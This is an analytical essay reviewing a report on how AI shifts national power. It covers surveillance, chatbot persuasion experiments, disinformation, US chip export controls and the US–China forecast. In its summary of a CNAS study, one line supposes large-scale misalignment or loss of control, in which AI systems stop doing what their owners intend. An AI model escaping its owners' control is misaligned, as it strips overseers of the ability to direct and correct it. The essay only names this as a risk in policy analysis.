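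Opponents of a government can use AI too. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, describe it as a tool of both repression and resistance. On their measure, the average level of digital repression across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, with increases in democracies such as the United States and Italy as well as in China and Russia. They consider AI a big cause, but the measure also covers internet shutdowns and older forms of censorship, which need no AI. Their examples of resistance show that digital technology can hurt a government, but they are also weak evidence about AI in particular. Protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh brought down their leaders with the help of smartphones and social media, and new channels of communication helped unseat a powerful incumbent in Hungary.

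### Persuasion made to measure

Daniels and Chang also worry that AI will make it cheaper to influence people abroad. They use the data scientist Chris Wiggins's term "reality jamming" for disinformation that machines write, aim at particular people and improve by trial and error, on the scale of the whole web. An operator might have a model write thousands of versions of a message, send them to different groups, measure which changed people's behaviour and base the next batch on those. Daniels and Chang treat this as a speculative, longer-term capability.

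Experiments have since confirmed part of the idea. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added much less. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Training and instructions therefore seem to matter more than the personal targeting that the CSET report stresses.

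In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before real elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was about four times the effect of typical video advertisements in earlier presidential elections. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points.

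These people had agreed to take part in a study and answered questions soon afterwards. A foreign government would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Suppose it reaches 2 percent of ten million voters and 3 percent of those switch sides. That is 6,000 votes, which changes the margin by 12,000, or 0.12 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close election. Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025) included the cost of getting people's attention and estimated that persuading a voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, against about $100 by ordinary campaigning. But they also found ordinary campaigning much easier to scale up.

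Known state campaigns have used AI mainly to produce more material. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped five covert operations, including some from Russia, China and Iran, and that its tools had not noticeably increased their audiences. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues, examines a website linked to Russia that began using OpenAI's models in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. A system described in documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, is closer to reality jamming. The documents, which researchers at Vanderbilt University made public in 2025, describe it as profiling people and producing propaganda to suit them, with Hong Kong and Taiwan among its targets. GoLaxy denied this, and the documents do not show that the system changed anyone's mind.

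Daniels and Chang also use Taiwan as an example, writing that if AI could decisively sway public opinion, China might decide that propaganda was its best means of absorbing the island. Microsoft said that Taiwan's January 2024 presidential election was the first foreign election in which it had seen a state-backed group use AI-made content, including fake audio of a former candidate endorsing a rival. Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing opposed, won anyway. China has since held several large military exercises around Taiwan, so it has not replaced force with persuasion.

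### Attacks on markets

False information can also move money. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Trading programs reacted to the message, and American shares lost roughly $130 billion in value before recovering within minutes. (The report's endnote tentatively blames Syrian dissidents. The group that claimed the attack, the Syrian Electronic Army, in fact supported the Syrian government.)

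Daniels and Chang conclude that states may increasingly combine information warfare with economic warfare. The Associated Press hack shows that automated traders can spread the effects of a lie faster than people can check it. But the hackers needed only the password to an account that traders trusted, not AI, and the damage ended as soon as the Associated Press corrected the story. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, pushed American shares down by only about 0.3 percent for a few minutes. To do lasting harm, an attacker would probably have to strike during a real crisis, when the truth is harder to establish.

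### Changed aims or cheaper means?

So far, the evidence mostly shows states using AI to pursue their existing aims more cheaply. China's leaders wanted to prevent unrest, control public debate and absorb Taiwan long before they had modern AI. *Guided Intelligence*, a Swedish Psychological Defence Agency study of Chinese influence operations, similarly describes the Communist Party as adapting "long-standing geopolitical objectives" to AI.

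Some observers do see a change of purpose. The China analyst Bill Bishop, quoted in Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (2025), says that the leadership has moved from regulating AI as an industry to using it for social control. This is a change in what China wants from AI, but its aims towards its citizens may be the same as before. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) argues that AI lets the government shape how people think as well as suppress ideas. But the Party has long used schools and state media to shape how people think.

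Within China, the monitoring of minority languages is the best candidate for a changed aim. Ryan and colleagues found that the state is paying for models that can analyse Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean text, video and audio, because companies see too little profit in them. China also wants to use the technology on speakers of these languages in other countries. The wish to control these groups is old, but lower costs may be leading the state to watch people it was once impractical to monitor.

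The authoritarian temptation would be easiest to see in weak democracies. Beraja and colleagues found that purchases of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest coincided with a decline in the quality of elections in weak democracies and autocracies, but not in mature democracies. Cheap surveillance may have tempted leaders to tighten their grip, but it is at least as likely that they had already decided to do so and bought the technology as part of the plan. A better test would be whether governments that acquired it for another reason, such as fighting crime, later became more repressive. However, the shift away from conquest took generations, so a few years of data cannot rule out a change of aims.

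### Three open questions for democracies

Daniels and Chang think it is too early to judge how AI will affect democracies, and they leave three questions open. One is whether information technology will strengthen what they call "mob majoritarianism", the democratic counterpart of the conformity that authoritarian governments impose. If everyone feels pressure to agree with the majority, a democracy becomes less able to notice mistakes and reform its institutions.

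Another question is how far a democracy can benefit from disagreement before information attacks turn it into instability. Daniels and Chang cite work by Henry Farrell and Bruce Schneier that helps explain the danger. Citizens of a democracy can safely disagree about policy, but they need to share some beliefs about how elections work and who won. An attacker who undermines those beliefs can do serious damage without changing any votes, and experiments that measure support for candidates would not detect that damage.

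Western democracy rests on the idea that individuals are the best judges of their own interests. The question Daniels and Chang consider most fundamental is what happens to this idea when machines can predict or shape people's choices better than the people themselves can. The persuasion experiments suggest that this problem may arise sooner than the question implies, because the chatbots changed people's minds without knowing much about them, mainly by making more claims than people could check.

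## What did the report advise the United States to do, and how has the advice fared?

Daniels and Chang end with advice to American leaders, which they call "opportunities", on adapting to AI, responding to states' altered goals, and allowing for AI's different effects on different countries. The advice fills about a page and doesn't include budgets, deadlines or an order of priority. Much of it was already common in Washington. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, made many of the same recommendations four months earlier, so later policies that match the advice are not evidence that the report influenced them.

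### Adapting to AI

The longest part of the advice follows from the evolutionary view, in which the states that adjust best gain power. Daniels and Chang want the United States to study how its rivals and fast-changing medium-sized countries use AI, and to lead in producing, using and sharing compute. They want AI engineering to become a rigorous discipline, and they want defence and intelligence agencies to keep reforming how they manage data. They also see skilled immigration as a way to gain access to scientific breakthroughs.

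The government has done the most about compute. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories, and a pilot programme launched in January 2024 gave academic researchers access to AI computing. Washington has also started to share compute abroad, which Daniels and Chang thought might give countries new reasons to form partnerships. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each.

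The Pentagon's record is mixed. In 2022 it merged its main data and AI offices into one, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed services to share catalogues of their data and told the department to deploy leading AI models within 30 days of their public release. But in May 2025 he had cut the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half, to 46 people. Deploying models faster with fewer testers fits the race view better than Daniels and Chang's call for more testing.

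Immigration policy has moved furthest from the report's advice. President Biden told agencies in October 2023 to make visas easier for AI specialists to get, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions to bring workers from abroad on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. A leading AI company can pay this for a researcher who earns far more, but a university laboratory or a small firm often can't. The fee therefore does less harm to the supply of elite AI researchers than to the wider supply of scientists, whom Daniels and Chang expected AI to make more valuable.

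### Withholding compute

Daniels and Chang do not include export controls in the opportunities they list, although they note that the United States and its allies hold the key inputs for advanced AI chips. Controls have since become central to American policy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, and Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describe several reversals in that policy.

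| Date | Decision | China's access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce begins a series of controls on advanced chips and chip-making tools | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits | Tighter |
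| May 2025 | The administration says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The administration lets H20 sales resume | Looser |
| January 2026 | Commerce agrees to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

By 11 May, following the January 2026 decision, Commerce had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to Huamani and Rugaber (2026), in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. If all these chips had shipped, they would have added more than 40 percent to the compute that Epoch AI's estimates imply China had at the end of 2025. But Nvidia described its shipments as limited and said in November that it had stopped them.

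The November rule deals with renting computing power. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still use them remotely in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more computing power than about 760 H100 chips provide. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes that the rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, following allegations about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a company that rents computing power to Chinese firms.

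Policy was still changing in December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on 20 November that no further restrictions were necessary. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two weeks later congressional leaders had agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One, not yet law, would for at least 18 months ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200.

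Export controls fit awkwardly with the evolutionary view, which describes what happens once a technology has spread widely. The controls aim to stop that spread, so that simply having the technology remains an advantage. This could work for a time, but repeated reversals of the controls let China stockpile chips while still giving it a reason to build its own.

### Responding to altered goals

If AI makes surveillance and propaganda more tempting to governments, the United States could try to make the alternatives more attractive. Daniels and Chang suggest using technology to promote democracy, developing AI that depends less on centralised data, and helping social and economic institutions adapt faster to information attacks.

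On democracy, the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced a joint initiative in December 2021 to keep surveillance technology away from governments that abuse human rights. American support for democracy abroad has since shrunk. In July 2025 the Trump administration finished closing the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had provided much of that support.

The advice on data relies on techniques such as federated learning. Several hospitals can each train a shared model on their own patients' records and send only the changes in the model to a central computer, so nobody has to collect all the records in one place. The American and British governments announced prizes for such techniques in December 2021 and named the winners in March 2023. Leading AI companies instead trained their models on enormous central collections of text and images. Federated learning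 would reduce the advantage of a state that holds everyone's records, but a police force could still use a face-recognition model trained this way to watch everyone.

The United States has mostly gone against the advice on information attacks. Congress let the authority of the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, lapse in December 2024, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi had disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force that February. Supporters of the closures said such offices had encouraged the censorship of Americans. Daniels and Chang do not discuss this objection, but it is a serious one for their approach because they count pluralism among America's main strengths. A defence against foreign propaganda has to keep the government from deciding which domestic opinions are acceptable.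 Closing the offices removes that danger but leaves the country less able to detect foreign campaigns.

### Allies with their own interests

The new elements of power that AI creates, the factors it changes and the goals it alters may differ from country to country. Daniels and Chang therefore advise the United States to learn from competitors without assuming that they think as it does, and to share insights with allies before expecting them to match American policies. They add that, "perhaps most significantly", the United States may need to consider how AI will change what its allies want.

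In June 2026, Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026). The government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. It later lifted both restrictions, but allies had learned that their access to the best AI depended on decisions in Washington.

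Winter-Levy and his co-authors argue that a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is slow and the gap is small, a country can do well by adopting whatever is available. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the means and the motive to restrict access, so a middle power needs something Washington cannot easily do without, such as a key position in the chip supply chain. They consider such leverage valuable in almost every future. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful choice.

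American chip rules have given allies and partners more reason to seek such leverage. The AI Diffusion Rule put 18 close partners in a favoured group and left out others, including Poland, a NATO member. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Morrison Foerster notes that qualifying users with American headquarters are exempt, provided they meet reporting requirements. A Singaporean company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one.

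This supports Daniels and Chang's advice to think about allies' interests, but they did not say what those interests would become. The change also comes as much from American decisions as from AI itself. A more predictable policy on access would probably reduce allies' wish for independence, though the wish would remain while two countries have most of the compute.

### Could an early lead become permanent?

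The advice assumes that the United States will have decades to adapt. Supporters of a revived form of the race view disagree, because they think whoever first builds very capable AI might use it to stay ahead for good.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND Corporation study, Sytsma (2026) examined when this could happen. His model has two competing economies, a leader and a follower. Some forces widen the gap between them: better AI is easier to put to use, wider use generates experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Other forces, chiefly imitation by the follower, close the gap. Sytsma simulated thousands of cases, varying the strength of each force.

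The gap eventually closed in only about 20 to 24 percent of cases. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which would require the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's each year. That percentage of cases depended on the length of the leader's head start and how quickly capital moved.

These percentages are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. They depend heavily on one number, which determines whether a lead in AI quality grows or shrinks by itself. Sytsma drew it evenly from a range between −0.3 and 0.5, so it was positive in roughly five eighths of the cases. In his model, every case with a positive number diverges, so at most about three eighths could have converged. The number was positive in 96 percent of the cases with a hundredfold gap. The model also assumes that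 AI can fully replace human labour and works reliably.

Once the leader's income was five times the follower's, Sytsma let the follower slow the leader's progress by restricting its access to computing hardware. The table shows the most useful result, which is how often this prevented a hundredfold gap.

| Strength of the restrictions | When a lead in AI quality feeds itself | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
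| Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Strong | 12% | 93% |

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat AI chips as a currency of power in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), much as Daniels and Chang treat compute as a new element of national power. But Hendrycks and his co-authors do not conclude that the United States should race for permanent dominance, because they expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to it, for example with cyberattacks on data centres. They argue that this threat could deter everyone from trying. According to Sytsma's results, a follower has a reason to act early, which makes such sabotage more plausible and the race more dangerous.

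Whether a lasting lead is possible therefore depends mainly on whether AI can speed up its own development faster than rivals can copy the results. By late 2026 AI was speeding up research at the leading companies, but it was still poor at inventing training methods by itself. A large American advantage in chips had produced a lead of only months. This evidence favours Daniels and Chang for now, but that would change if the American lead began to grow without a matching rise in America's share of chips.

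### Spreading and using AI

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that inventing a technology matters less than spreading it through the economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies three industrial revolutions. Germany led in chemical science in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the strongest economy. Ding attributes this to its training of many ordinary mechanical engineers, who could bring machine tools into one industry after another. In the 1980s Japan led in important parts of electronics, but the United States was better at spreading computing and kept its economic lead.

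Ding agrees with Daniels and Chang that AI's largest effects come over decades and depend on institutions. But Daniels and Chang expect AI to favour countries with the best scientists, while Ding argues from history that it will favour countries with a broad supply of competent engineers. Daniels and Chang's proposal to make AI engineering a proper discipline is closer to Ding's argument than their claim about elite talent is.

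The main objection to Ding is that he studied only technologies that people had to install and operate. If AI systems can redesign a factory's work by themselves, a shortage of engineers may no longer slow adoption. Ding is probably right if companies with equal access to a model continue to get very different results from it, because that would mean skills and organisation still matter.

A related argument is that even a country with very capable AI must still turn it into power. Jacob Stokes makes it in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which considers a world where artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, exists or is about to. AGI would have to do specific valuable things more cheaply than the alternatives. Stokes proposes five ways in which it could change the balance between the United States and China:

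- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems stop doing what their owners intend
- the political effects that follow from all this.

Loss of control or political upheaval could weaken the leading country. Daniels and Chang discuss accidents, but not a general failure to control AI. Otherwise CNAS is close to their view that power depends on context and adaptation. Stokes also differs from those who expect a permanent lead. He recommends that the United States be ready to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if the country in second place can still catch up.

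The June 2026 restrictions are a small example of conversion. The United States turned its lead in models into power over other countries almost at once by temporarily cutting off their access, but this also gave those countries a reason to depend less on the United States.

Experts disagree about how widely the ability to build the best AI will spread. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, surveyed more than 350 foreign-policy specialists about their expectations for 2035. Forty-six percent expected that only two or three actors would be able to develop frontier models, while 54 percent expected that dozens of states and other groups would. Only 10 percent gave answers near the middle of the scale. More than 60 percent thought a government takeover of a leading AI company, or a serious accident, would concentrate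 the technology. More than 65 percent thought a major open release of a frontier model would spread it.

The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the split could reflect different ideas of what counts as spreading, or disagreement over whether larger training runs will keep producing better AI. The survey asked who will build frontier AI, while Ding's theory is about who will use it well. Two or three countries could build every leading model while dozens use them productively, so even a clear majority predicting concentration would not have been evidence against his theory.

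### The forecast for the United States and China

Daniels and Chang end with a long-run forecast, which they call speculative. They think America's main problems are more temporary than China's and its main strengths more enduring. They read history as showing that successful societies put few obstacles in the way of change and limit the harm from intellectual conformity. China has built dynamic organisations that may keep adapting for another 10 to 20 years, but authoritarian rule will eventually make it harder for people to challenge mistakes. The United States faces a decade of rigid institutions, and AI may make its politics harder still. But it has pluralism, an ability to renew itself and access to talent from around the world.

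Five years is too short to test a forecast about decades, but events since 2021 have made it less clear what "enduring" means. Access to global talent depends partly on visa rules, which a president can change in a day. China has started to compete for that talent. In October 2025 it introduced a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers who do not yet have a job offer. Chinese AI companies have stayed within months of American ones despite censorship and a shortage of chips. This is consistent with the forecast, under which China's organisations may do well at first, so its main claim about China will be hard to check before the 2030s.

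The report also assumed that China's economy would "very likely" be larger than America's for the foreseeable future. Whether it is larger depends on the measure. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower prices of many things in China, the report put China at 18.3 percent of world output in 2017 and the United States at 15.3 percent. International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025 make China's economy about a third larger. At market exchange rates, China's economy has never been the larger of the two. It reached about three quarters of the American total in 2021 and had fallen below two thirds by 2025. China's real growth was faster over that period, but higher American inflation, very low Chinese inflation and a weaker yuan outweighed it.

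Purchasing power parity better measures what China can buy at home, such as soldiers' labour, construction and electricity, while market exchange rates better measure what it can buy abroad, including foreign chips when it can get them. On Beckley's measure, GDP times GDP per person, China had about a tenth of the American score in 2025 at market rates and a little over two fifths at purchasing power parity. The assumption that China has the larger economy is therefore safe only for resources it can produce itself, which do not yet include the best AI chips.
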